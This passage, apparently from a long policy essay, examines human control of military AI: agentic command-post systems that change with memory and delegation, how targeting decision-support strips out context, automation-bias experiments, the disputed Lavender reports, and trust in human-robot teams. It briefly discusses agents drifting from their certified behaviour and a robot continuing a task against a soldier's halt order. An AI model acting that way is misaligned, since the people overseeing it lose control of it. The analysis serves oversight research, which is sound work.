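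Explaining and predicting are also less separate than Wood's division of labour implies. Familiarity helps an operator predict what a system will do in situations like those she has already seen. In the river example, the operator had learned the wrong rule from a hundred flights, and only somebody who knew why the drone kept away from villages could have foreseen what it would do in the next valley. That person might well be an engineer in a laboratory. The engineer can turn the explanation into a stated limit, "follows rivers, including through villages", which the operator can use on the battlefield without reading the explanation or understanding the navigation software.

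The comparison with soldiers and dogs is weaker in other ways. An officer can ask a soldier what he intends to do, and a court can try him for what he does. A dog's handler is usually close enough to call it back and normally works with one dog for years, while a drone operator may have thirty machines whose software changed overnight. One advantage of machines is that testers can run a program ten thousand times and apply the results to every identical copy. But 300 independent trials without a failure only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent in the conditions tested.

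Explanations also serve purposes beyond helping the operator at the moment of use. Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* calls for a legal requirement that would prohibit some kinds of system outright, give weapons reviewers something to examine, and help courts assign responsibility. Wood's argument mostly does not apply to these purposes, since he accepts that explanations are valuable before and after a mission.

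### When the system changes after training

Both of Wood's articles exclude systems that learn in the field. This is reasonable, because an operator's familiarity with a system is less useful if the system keeps changing. Agentic systems can change in this way without retraining, and they are already being brought into command posts. According to Richard and colleagues, the US Department of War launched Agent Network in June 2026, a capability in which agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options.

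Richard and colleagues point out that an agent that retains information between sessions is not the same system from one week to the next, even if nobody has declared an update. Suppose an agent plans the bridge survey every morning, and an officer twice rejects its plan for being too slow. The agent stores these rejections and begins to choose lower, more direct routes that pass closer to houses. An operator who learned in June that the agent keeps well clear of houses will be wrong in July, and she will have received no update notice prompting her to retrain.

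An agent may also choose its own tools and sources of information while it works. If it switches to a map that does not show a new refugee camp, it may plan a route over the camp even though its reasoning about avoiding people has not changed. An operator with a correct mental model of the agent could still predict the wrong route because she has the old map in mind.

When one agent can delegate to others, the operator may not know which system she has to understand. Richard and colleagues note that subagents can join after certification, and that a group of agents can behave in ways that are hard to attribute to any one of them. For example, an operator might give a goal to a planning agent she knows well, which then hands the flying to an agent she has never seen. She may know that the planner treats "avoid the village" as a firm rule, but not whether the flying agent treats it as a preference.

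An agent is harder to predict when its task takes more steps. Richard and colleagues treat the whole sequence of steps as the behaviour to be tested, because each output becomes the next input. If an operator can correctly predict each step 98 per cent of the time, and the steps are independent, she will predict a whole 20-step sequence correctly only about 67 per cent of the time (0.98²⁰). Many wrong predictions will be harmless, such as mistaking the order in which the drone visits two bridges. But an unexpected early step can put the agent in a situation she never considered, and her accuracy on later steps then falls below 98 per cent.

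Puscas concludes that operators need additional training to help them build appropriate mental models of systems that keep learning. Such training is surely needed, but a course cannot keep up with an agent that changes within days. Richard and colleagues suggest managing the remaining uncertainty through measures such as monitoring the system in service, re-measuring its normal behaviour, and setting conditions under which old test evidence expires. An armed force could likewise let an operator's qualification lapse when the agent's tools, subagents or behaviour change beyond a set amount. It could also erase the agent's memory after each mission, though the agent would then lose anything useful it had learned.

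Richard and colleagues also list constraints that software enforces while the agent runs. For example, a separate program might block any flight below 100 metres over buildings, whatever route the agent has planned. The operator would then not have to predict how the agent weighs speed against the privacy of people inside, but she would have to know that the block works and what it doesn't cover. This block would not stop the agent from flying low over a funeral in an open field.

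## Awareness when a decision-support system supplies the information

With a decision-support system, a person must agree before anyone acts on its output. She is supposed to check the system, but most of what she knows about the situation comes from it. If it has misclassified a herder as a fighter, she can study her screen for an hour without finding the mistake.

*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) lists three uses of decision-support systems. They can describe a situation by collecting and organising data, predict what will happen from patterns in past data, or advise on what to do. A single targeting system might do all three, and an operator who sees only the advice has to work out what the system did in the earlier stages.

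### From the camera to the approval button

Suppose that at 07:10 a drone films a goatherd carrying a rifle, and by 07:50 he appears on an officer's screen as a recommended target. Each step in between removes information the officer would need to find the error.

| Step | What happens | What is lost | What the officer has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | A drone films part of a hillside | Whatever is outside the frame, including most of the goats | Which sensor, at what time, and where it was not pointing |
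| Classification | Software labels him "armed man, 0.91" and crops the picture | The goats at the edge, because the software has no label for herding | What the labels mean and how often each is wrong in such a place |
| Ranking | Software adds a phone record and places him fourth of 60 | How weak each piece of evidence is by itself | Which sources contributed, and what score puts someone on the list |
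| Recommendation | The screen shows "strike" | Other options, such as waiting or looking again | Which options the software compared |
| Approval | She presses a button | Her doubts, since the log records only yes or no | What may have changed since 07:10, and who could find out |

The source of the information matters because a photograph, a label and a red symbol on a map may all come from one frame of video. If they do, they count as a single piece of evidence, as did the suspicion that the crew over Uruzgan repeated back to the controller.

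The age of the data limits what it can show about the present. At a walking pace of 5 kilometres an hour, the man could be more than 3 kilometres from where the drone filmed him 40 minutes earlier, and someone else could now be standing at the filmed location.

The confidence score is easy to mistake for the probability that the man is a fighter. At best, a score of 0.91 means that 91 per cent of the people who get it are armed men. If only one armed man in five in this valley is a fighter, the probability that he is one is about 18 per cent (0.91 × 0.2).

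The operator has the most difficulty knowing what the software left out, because nothing on the screen shows that it is missing. Bode points out that these systems' outputs lack the context people usually need to understand how others behave. In this case, the missing context is a herd of goats. Bode also warns that a human who comes in only at the end of the process has nominal control at best.

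### Two experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead a person to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the system raised no alert (an error of omission). The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to follow it.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or the enemy's, using features such as the shape of the tail. They did five practice rounds and then ten real ones. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice from what they believed was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice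 was right.

People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice, but this understates how readily they followed advice that contradicted them. Advice that is right half the time contradicts a first answer half the time, however good the person is at the task. If people almost never changed their answers when the adviser agreed with them, they changed them in roughly 46 per cent of disagreements.

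The estimated chance of switching after AI advice varied with people's background in AI. It was 20 per cent for those with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. A short introductory course on AI might therefore make military officers more likely to defer to AI advice.

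Switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias, because a person who replaces a wrong answer with a right one has used the advice well. Some evidence suggests that people with more AI background were better at choosing when to switch. Among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of correct decisions about the advice rose from around 50 to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased.

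Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, made the stakes more vivid by showing participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction left by a drone strike. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile.

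| | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 people online |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. Its appearance mattered little, since people still reversed their answers 65.1 per cent of the time when a plain machine showed its verdict in a text box. The robot's agreement was harmful in a less obvious way, because people who kept their answer after it agreed became about 16 percentage points more confident, although the agreement was random and gave them no information.

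The fall in accuracy depends on how bad the advice was. If a robot disagrees at random with a person who is right 72 per cent of the time, the robot will be wrong in 72 per cent of their disagreements. If a system is instead right 90 per cent of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the person's, it will be right in about 78 per cent of their disagreements (0.252 ÷ 0.324), and the person would usually do well to defer. The experiment therefore shows that people will defer in a simulated decision to kill without any evidence that the adviser is good, but not that deferring to software is foolish in general.

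None of these participants selected targets professionally. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures. Horowitz and Kahn, however, argue that there is no reason to expect the public to differ from the people who would identify aircraft in real operations.

### What happened with military cadets

Their follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), casts doubt on that. In May 2025 they gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age from the earlier sample who had been to university. In the easier rounds, where anyone could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. For only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimates are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

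These lower figures still include people whom the bad advice could not mislead because their first answer was already wrong. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and civilians 52 per cent. If they did about as well in the real rounds, cadets abandoned a correct answer in roughly 11 per cent of the cases where the AI contradicted it, and civilians in roughly 35 per cent.

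Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and they conclude that aversion is more common than bias. The count looks doubtful because it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right, and keeping a right answer is not aversion. They say they used only advice that contradicted the cadet's first answer, but the results table has 516 trials. That is close to the total number of trials with AI advice in the five easier rounds, which would be about 519 for 236 cadets who received it in 44 per cent of rounds.

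Aversion to automation can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues say the combat system on the *Vincennes* correctly identified the Iranian airliner before the crew overrode it. But Wood's source blamed the same crew partly for overconfidence in the system. People can evidently trust a system in general and still reject a correct output.

The cadets' better result may come from their training, but we can't tell from this study. The cadets volunteered, were better at the task, and took it three years after the civilians, by which time many more people had used AI. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser supposedly had "extensive testing and training". Kahn and colleagues interpret this as good calibration, which it might be in a real command post. In the experiment, though, the cadets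 were responding to a label, because both advisers were wrong equally often.

The most important difference from the robot experiment may be that participants could look at the aircraft and the guide, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to compare with the robot's opinion. No study has tested this explanation directly, and the tasks differ in many other ways. If the explanation is right, the officer will find it easier to resist a wrong recommendation when she can look at something the software did not produce.

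Advice can also change how people weigh lives. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command centre. The cadets then faced an invented war dilemma with five options, from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their choice. The robot and the human were almost equally persuasive. When the adviser then argued for protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again, and about half of the 30 returned to their original choice.

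The dilemma has no correct answer, so a change of mind is not an error. But the advice contained no new facts. Each piece drew attention to one consideration, and many cadets gave that consideration more weight while it was in front of them. A recommendation screen that shows a target's value but not the people around it could similarly affect an officer's moral awareness.

### Lavender

The best-known allegations about decision support in war concern Lavender, a system of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF). On 3 April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the IDF used Lavender in Gaza to mark suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad for bombing. Common Dreams says the reporter, Yuval Abraham, spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand involvement.

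According to the summary in Longreads (2024), early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to examine the underlying intelligence. One source said people often served as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, to make sure it was a man. The army allegedly knew that about 10 per cent of the cases were errors, and that the system sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group. Nover's *Israel’s lethal AI* gives the Guardian's figure of 37,000 potential targets.

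In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), the IDF denied that it uses an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described its information systems as tools for analysts, who must independently examine whether each target is lawful. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the IDF told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives eligible for attack. The IDF also says that it strikes only military targets and operatives, and follows the rules on proportionality and precautions.

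The two accounts overlap more than the denial suggests. A database that cross-references sources about suspected militants could still produce a list of names, and whether it "identifies" anyone depends on how officers use the list. The accounts conflict over whether officers examined each name independently. An order to do so is consistent with both, since soldiers may not follow it when commanders press them for more targets.

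The evidence about Lavender is thinner than the number of articles suggests. The sources are anonymous, and Fortune (2024) notes that +972 shared their accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's report does not confirm the story independently. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says that nobody can fully assess the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection. Kahn and colleagues think the claim that operators had only seconds was "likely incorrect". Citing a Washington Post investigation, they say the IDF's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders would accept. This would shift responsibility to whoever set the threshold, but a low threshold also puts more wrong names on the list.

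The error rate is also uncertain because of how the intelligence unit measured it. Ynetnews reports, from the same sources, that the unit checked a random sample and found Lavender 90 per cent accurate. The unit was therefore testing its own system by its own idea of who counts as a militant. A sample also leaves a margin of error. If the unit had checked 100 names and found 10 wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere between 5 and 18 per cent. The rate does not identify which of the unchecked names are wrong.

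If the allegations are true, automation bias is only part of the explanation. An officer who follows a rule to accept the list is obeying her superiors, and training her to doubt machines would change little. Kahn and colleagues also make this distinction, treating an instruction to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants as a decision by the organisation.

### A thousand recommendations at twenty seconds each

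The reported figures are disputed, but they help in estimating what such a review could achieve. One person who spends 20 seconds on each of 1,000 recommendations needs about five and a half hours without a break. If 10 per cent are wrong, 100 of the people recommended should not be on the list, and the reviewer encounters one of them every 3 minutes and 20 seconds on average.

| Time for each recommendation | Total time | Reviewers needed for one eight-hour shift |
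|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 11 |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 63 |

More time helps reviewers only if they can use it to learn more about whether an entry is right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 entries are wrong, but the reviewers see only the software's output, in which right and wrong entries look the same. If they rejected 170 entries that made them uneasy, about 17 of those would be wrong and 153 right. About 83 of the 830 they approved would also be wrong, so the error rate among approved entries would still be 10 per cent.

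Suppose the reviewers now have an independent source, such as fresh video or an informant who knows the valley, which exposes 80 of the 100 wrong entries and also casts doubt on 90 of the 900 right ones. They again reject 170 recommendations, but the 830 they approve now contain only 20 wrong ones, or 2.4 per cent. The reviewers are equally strict in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from the information the source gives them.

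Checking that the target is a man uses independent information but finds few errors, because it cannot distinguish a fighter from a male civilian. If 10 of the 100 wrong entries in a list of 1,000 were women, the check would remove those 10 and reduce the error rate only from 10 per cent to 9.1 per cent (90 of 990).

A confidence score could help reviewers decide where to look. If they spent all 20,000 seconds on the 200 lowest-scoring recommendations, they would have 100 seconds for each. This works if the wrong entries tend to have low scores. The goatherd's entry is wrong but scored 0.91, so it would probably pass without close review. Reviewers also need to examine a few high-scoring recommendations at random to learn how often such errors occur.

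The discussion above concerns people wrongly put on the list. Even a correct identification does not show who else is in the building, so verifying the target and estimating civilian harm, as the law requires, would also take up part of the 20 seconds.

### Targeting with AI in 2026

Official promises have since become more elaborate. Richard and colleagues report that the US Department of War, when it announced Agent Network in June 2026, committed itself to "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. This is a statement of intent about a new system, not yet evidence of how well officers will be able to check the options the system presents.

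Because agents choose their own sources, they add a step at the start of the process in the table above. Suppose an agent searches 1,000 intelligence reports, opens 40 and cites six. An officer can read the six and find that they support the recommendation, while one of the 960 reports the agent never opened describes herders carrying rifles. To judge what is missing, she would need to know what the agent searched for and be able to run her own search.

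Most of what is known about AI in the American and Israeli war against Iran comes from the press. Kahn and colleagues, relying on a Bloomberg report of March 2026, write that US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System extensively. Maven combines data from many sensors and uses computer vision to help find targets. Senior commanders reportedly got information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Kahn and colleagues call such systems a key part of how American forces could attack thousands of targets in a short time.

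Fast delivery of information can be followed by careful or careless review. Staff who no longer spend hours collecting reports could use that time to check them, or commanders could use it to attack more targets. The reported number of strikes suggests that at least some of the time was used to attack more targets, but it does not show how long anyone spent on each strike.

Staff reductions raise a similar question. According to Kahn and colleagues, before 2026 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with 20 people and matched a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000. Many of those 2,000 presumably did routine work that software does better. Some of them also looked at the raw images, and any of them might have asked about the goats. A large staff doesn't guarantee that someone will ask, as the Uruzgan strike showed, but a staff of 20 makes it much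 less likely.

### Is there a loop at all?

Officials often answer worries about decision-support systems by saying that a human stays in the loop. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that this phrase misdescribes such systems. They trace it to drawings by Thomas Sheridan and others of remotely controlled robots, whose sensors show the operator what her command did so that she can correct it. An officer who approves a target has no such feedback loop. She decides using information from many sources, and the outcome does not routinely go back to those sources.

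Wilson and colleagues suspect that people confuse two meanings of "in the loop". Someone who is "kept in the loop" about a project receives information and usually has to do nothing, whereas a person in a control loop changes what happens. An officer who almost always approves a system's recommendations is closer to the first, while the official description suggests the second. Wilson and colleagues call the use of such language to make a system look safe "humanwashing", after greenwashing. In civilian law, adding a token human can remove some rights under the EU's data protection regulation, because they apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing.

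Armed forces assess the damage after a strike, but a picture of a collapsed house shows that the bomb hit the house, not whether the man was a combatant. The feedback may even be misleading. Holbrook and colleagues mention the practice of assuming that people killed in strikes were combatants unless someone proves otherwise. If deaths recorded this way go back into the software as confirmed cases, the goatherd's death will count as a success and make the same mistake more likely next time.

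The paper's evidence about performance should be read with more caution. It cites a review by Vaccaro and others of over a hundred studies, which found that humans and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Teams did worse in decision tasks and in tasks where the AI alone was better than the humans alone. But a team can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than the human alone. If law or government policy does not allow software to decide on attacks alone, the comparison between officers with and without the software also matters.

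Wilson and colleagues would replace the loop with plainer questions about who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has any effect. A defence ministry could answer the last question with data it probably already has. If officers rejected 3 of 1,000 recommendations and a later inquiry found 100 errors among the 1,000, the officers made almost no difference, even if a diagram shows them in the loop.

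### Comparing the remedies

There is poor evidence for the obvious remedy, which is to show the officer a confidence score or an explanation. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that neither reliably helps people judge when to rely on AI, and that both can increase overreliance. Three other remedies are worth examining.

The officer could record what she thinks she sees before the software shows its recommendation. *Human-AI Complementarity* cites experiments in which making people think first in this way reduced overreliance, though according to Holbrook and colleagues, one of them was about planning healthy meals, a very different task from choosing targets. In all four of the experiments with civilians and cadets described above, participants recorded a first judgment, yet many still abandoned it. Those experiments had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so recording a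 judgment may have reduced overreliance, but not by enough. An inspector could also use the records to check how often officers change their minds to match the software, and how often they were right to.

The evidence that slower review helps on its own is weak. Holbrook's participants had unlimited time before giving their first answer, yet most reversals still occurred. They could not use that time to look at the marked image again. An officer with half an hour and only the software's summary is in much the same position. Reviewers still need time, because checks such as telephoning an informant take longer than 20 seconds.

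**Independent sources** are the remedy that the arithmetic most clearly supports, and they have some indirect experimental support. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw an AI's top two answers to difficult questions became 17.4 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right, but did not improve significantly when it was wrong. They adopted its wrong answers more often than not. The imbalance between right and wrong cases did not appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers. For the officer, this would mean watching the uncropped video and answering "What is he carrying?" and "What is around him?" before she learns that the software has labelled him a fighter.

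*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports an encouraging result from the civil courts, where people reviewed requests for rulings against defendants who had not responded. Reviewers with AI assistance accepted some wrong recommendations but caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they gained more from following good advice than they lost from following bad advice. A court reviewer can presumably check the documents when a recommendation looks odd. Nobody has shown that targeting officers would do as well, and the documents they have may be the output of another program.

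A second program that uses the same drone video is not an independent source. Fresh video from another angle is better, and a person who knows the herders may be better still. These sources are scarce and take time to consult. If a thorough check takes half an hour and a headquarters has 50 hours of reviewers' time a day, it can check 100 recommendations a day. If its software produces 1,000 a day, the other 900 have to wait, or someone will approve them with little more information than the software used.

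## Justified trust in human-machine teams

When a machine produces more than people can check, people have to accept some of its work on trust. This is a weakness in a targeting headquarters, but human-machine teaming, the fifth pattern described by van Diggelen and colleagues, includes such trust in the design. People and machines share a task, communicate when they need to, and work apart when they can. The researchers propose this pattern for settings so complex that no operator could foresee every relevant situation and predict how the machine would react.

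### Two soldiers and two robots

In their example, two soldiers and two dog-shaped robots search a house. The soldiers stay at the rear while the robots scout the tight and dangerous spaces. One robot detects a hidden compartment and alerts the soldiers, who secure the area and investigate. The other finds an insurgent in a closet with its heat camera and guides the soldiers to arrest him. For this to go well, each side needs information about the other:

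| Moment | What the soldiers need to know about the robots | What the robots' software needs to register about the soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| The robots go ahead | Which rooms they have searched, and what they count as "clear" | Where the soldiers are, and which rooms to leave alone |
| A robot detects a compartment | How often its sensors mistake an ordinary wall for one | Whether the soldiers have received the alert |
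| A robot detects someone in the closet | That heat reveals a person but not who the person is | That the soldiers are about to open the door, so it has to move aside |

The third row matters most for the person in the closet. A heat camera alone can't distinguish an insurgent from a child hiding from the soldiers. If the robot reports "insurgent", automation bias could lead the soldiers to open the door expecting to shoot.

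A robot's report of "clear" can also mislead. The eight soldiers in the Dutch virtual-reality study by van Diggelen and colleagues pointed out that this kind of robot sees from a height of about 70 centimetres, while a standing person sees from about 180, so it may report "clear" without having seen the top bunk. The soldiers also found it hard to tell whether a robot in front of them was their own or the enemy's.

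### Trust in place of watching

The two soldiers can't watch both robots, and nobody could have told the robots beforehand what to do about every closet. The robots' record in earlier searches can make up for some of this missing knowledge. In *Trust in automation*, a review that much later work builds on, Lee and See argue more generally that trust replaces supervision when direct observation becomes impractical.

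Trust can be defined as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. For example, a soldier may trust a robot but still leave it in the truck when there is no time to set it up.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Over-trust exceeds the machine's capabilities, and under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of them. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost much of the potential benefit.

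Justified trust is calibrated trust that is based on evidence. If a soldier assumes that a new robot works well and happens to be right, her trust is calibrated but not justified, because she would have trusted a bad robot just as much.

Suppose the robots search 200 rooms, of which 100 have cool walls and 100 have walls heated by the sun. Twenty rooms of each kind contain one hidden person. The robots find 19 of the 20 people in the cool rooms but only 12 of the 20 in the hot ones, and they raise no false alarms. They therefore report 169 rooms as clear, and nine of these contain somebody. If the soldiers always find anyone in a room they search themselves, their trust has these results:

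| Trust | "Clear" rooms they search again | Missed people they find | People still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-trust: they treat every room as cool and accept "clear" | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Under-trust: they treat every room as hot and check it | 169 | 9 | 0 |
| Calibrated: they check only the hot rooms | 88 | 8 | 1 |

Soldiers who under-trust the machine find everyone, but they have to enter 81 more rooms to find one more person, and every entry puts them and the residents at risk. Whether finding that person justifies the risk depends on who might be hiding.

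A soldier who knows only that the robots find 31 of 40 people (about 78 per cent) trusts them the right amount on average, but she can't tell which rooms to check. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that her trust changes too little when the robots' capability changes a lot. Her trust should also differ between functions, since a robot that is good at finding people may be bad at identifying them.

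Even calibrated trust may not improve the result. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's review of the field, reports conflicting experimental results on this. One reason is that calibration makes no difference when people and the machine tend to fail on the same cases. If the eight people in the hot rooms were behind false walls that the soldiers also overlooked, the soldiers would gain nothing by knowing which rooms to check.

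The Dutch soldiers expected trust in robots to grow slowly and collapse quickly, or, as they put it, "trust comes on foot but goes on horseback". A collapse is sometimes reasonable, depending on why the robot failed. If a robot with a long good record misses one person for no apparent reason, the soldiers should trust it only slightly less. If it missed the person because the wall was hot, they should trust it much less in hot rooms and about as much as before elsewhere. People do not seem to adjust their trust this precisely. According to the National Academies review, when highly reliable automation fails, people's trust tends to split into two clusters, and differences in how naturally trusting they are do not explain the split well.

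### Observability, predictability and directability

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) sets out how engineers can build machines that work in teams with people. It starts from interdependence, the relationships that people and machines use to manage what each needs from the other. A need is hard if the task fails when it isn't met, and soft if meeting it only offers a chance to do better. Soldiers need to hear that somebody is in a closet, for example, but a robot's tip that the back stairs are quieter is only helpful.

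Meeting one need usually creates another. In an example from the research, a blind person who gets a guide dog to help her navigate then needs a way to control where the dog leads her. Likewise, soldiers who send robots ahead for safety need to find out what the robots have seen.

Johnson and colleagues want designers to support three properties:

- **Observability:** each side can tell what the other is doing and what state it is in.
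- **Predictability:** each side can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan its own.
- **Directability:** each side can influence what the other does.

A robot could be any two of observable, predictable and directable without being the third. Suppose one stops at a doorway because another robot has detected a wire inside. Soldiers who see it stop but don't know why may assume it is faulty and walk in themselves. The National Academies committee warns that people may distrust a machine because it acts on information they don't have. A display that shows the wire makes the robot's reason for stopping observable. The soldiers also need to be able to predict that it will stop for any wire, and to send it around the back.

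Directability goes both ways, since the robot also directs the soldiers to the closet, but the two directions should not have equal force. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, propose that a machine should put shared goals, such as the commander's, ahead of the local goals of the person beside it. This may be sensible for a supply robot, but an order to stop should override the shared goal. If a soldier in the house orders a halt because she has seen a child, and the robot continues because the commander wants the building cleared by noon, she has lost control of it.

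Chiou and Lee also doubt that more information alone will sustain trust. They want machines to be responsive, which means anticipating what people need in varied situations and giving useful answers at the right time. They had drafted five criteria for testing responsiveness and were still checking them against the literature, with a study of human participants to follow.

### Staying ready to take over

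Under prior control, the operator can leave after giving her instructions, but in a team she has to stay ready to step in. Van Diggelen and colleagues accept that this is a drawback for anyone who hopes to replace people with machines. They expect her workload to be much lower than under real-time control, so that one person could work with several machines.

This may be too optimistic, because a soldier still has to reorient herself when a robot on the second floor signals for help, and people who mostly supervise are slow to do this. The National Academies committee expects this problem to continue even with more capable AI. Soldiers also get little practice at helping a robot that rarely needs it.

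Soldiers also can't tell from silence whether a robot has nothing to report or has broken down. Before separating, the team could agree on a time for the robot's next message. If the message doesn't come, the soldiers would treat every room the robot may have searched since its last report as unsearched. This requires almost no extra communication, though it would not reveal a robot that reports on time but inaccurately.

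### What the National Academies concluded

The committee rejects the assumption that a person and an AI together will do better than either alone. In its judgment they will do so only if people can meet four conditions:

- They understand and can predict the AI's behaviour.
- They develop appropriate trust in it.
- They make accurate decisions using what it tells them.
- They can control it in time and in a suitable way.

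An operator who trusts a system still needs to understand it. Trust covers the part of the system that she cannot observe or work out, and the less she understands, the more evidence she needs before relying on it.

A machine can communicate and still be a bad teammate, as one line of experiments in the review shows. Three-member teams controlled a remotely piloted aircraft, with software filling one of the roles. The software exchanged messages with the two humans in restricted English but did not anticipate what they needed to know. They had to ask for the information, which delayed their work on targets. They also began to behave like the software, until coordination broke down across the whole team. In the same research, software that modelled good coordination could subtly coach the humans to coordinate better. This suggests that a machine teammate changes how the people around it behave,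 so testing it alone won't show how the team will perform.

The review ends with 57 research objectives, which the committee calls prerequisites for safely introducing AI into critical operations. The committee placed some of them 10 to 15 years away.

### Has AI caught up since 2024?

In a paper for a 2024 conference, van Diggelen and colleagues judged that control through teaming was "not yet feasible". They thought the most advanced AI was only beginning to show basic team behaviour, and that large language models had brought some progress but not enough.

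The description of the machines' abilities is out of date, since the agentic systems now entering command posts can plan and delegate. But a system that can divide work among agents can't necessarily anticipate what a soldier needs to hear. Such systems also make justified trust harder to achieve, because an agent can change with use until its past performance is no longer a reliable guide to how it will behave.

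People are willing enough to trust machines. Some cadets changed their choices in the war dilemma on a robot's advice, which shows that a machine can influence soldiers, but not that their trust in it is justified.

The clearest military case for teaming is the collaborative combat aircraft, an uncrewed jet meant to fly with a crewed fighter. Two American prototypes made their first flights in 2025. A fighter pilot is too busy to supervise such an aircraft continuously, and she cannot plan everything before take-off because the enemy's behaviour is unpredictable. She needs to see its fuel, weapons and current task at a glance, to predict what it will do if she turns away or the link fails, and to be able to call off its attack. To justify her trust, testers would have to go beyond first flights and record how the aircraft behaves over time beside a crewed fighter, including when the enemy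 jams the link or she abandons the plan.

Experiments with other aircraft are only indirectly relevant. Wang, Hou and colleagues (*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, 2025) tracked how trust forms, persists and declines in people working with an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. They argue that older models, which list the factors behind trust, don't account for how it changes over time. The study is useful for training crews, but it covers normal autonomous flight, whereas a combat pilot most needs to know when to stop trusting the system.

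Squadrons will also receive aircraft they have never flown with. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) compares ways of familiarising people with an AI teammate for high-stakes work. A model card is a short document on what a system is for and how well it performs. Soldiers could learn from the search robots' card that the robots miss eight people in twenty when the walls are hot, before using them to search a house.

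On this evidence, the 2024 verdict still seems right for weapons, though the reason now lies more in what people can justifiably believe about the machines than in what the machines can do. A limited form of teaming looks much closer for unarmed robots in a house search, where soldiers can check a robot's report by opening a door.

### Who answers for a teammate

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to calling machines teammates. He asks whether designers can build machines that fit this image or whether "users [will] be misled, deceived, and disappointed". He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves people's goals and that people remain in control.

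In war, calling humans and machines a "team" could obscure who is responsible. Suppose a robot reports an insurgent in the closet, a soldier fires through the door, and a child dies. A report that "the team misidentified a civilian" spreads the blame over four members, two of which are robots that no court can try. The soldier can say she trusted the robot as a teammate, and the officer who sent the robots can say he wasn't there.

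The National Academies committee replies that a team doesn't have to consist of equals. Armed forces have long worked with dogs and sea mammals without giving them the authority or responsibility of a soldier. The committee holds that humans should generally have authority over the AI, and that who controls whom is a separate question from who is on the team. It also considers the word "team" useful to designers. A soldier relies on a rifle or a map, but neither adapts to what she does, so a designer who thinks of a robot only as a tool may forget to plan how it and the soldier will coordinate.

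This answers the objection that the word implies equality, but not the worry about how people will use the word in a report after something has gone wrong. The comparison with dogs helps here because a military dog has a named handler. A robot could have one too, and the search order could state who decides whether to act on the robot's reports. But if nobody had told the handler about the hot walls, she would be a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure she had little control over. The people who tested the robot and those who issued it to her are responsible for that omission.

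## Testing whether operators have the awareness that control needs

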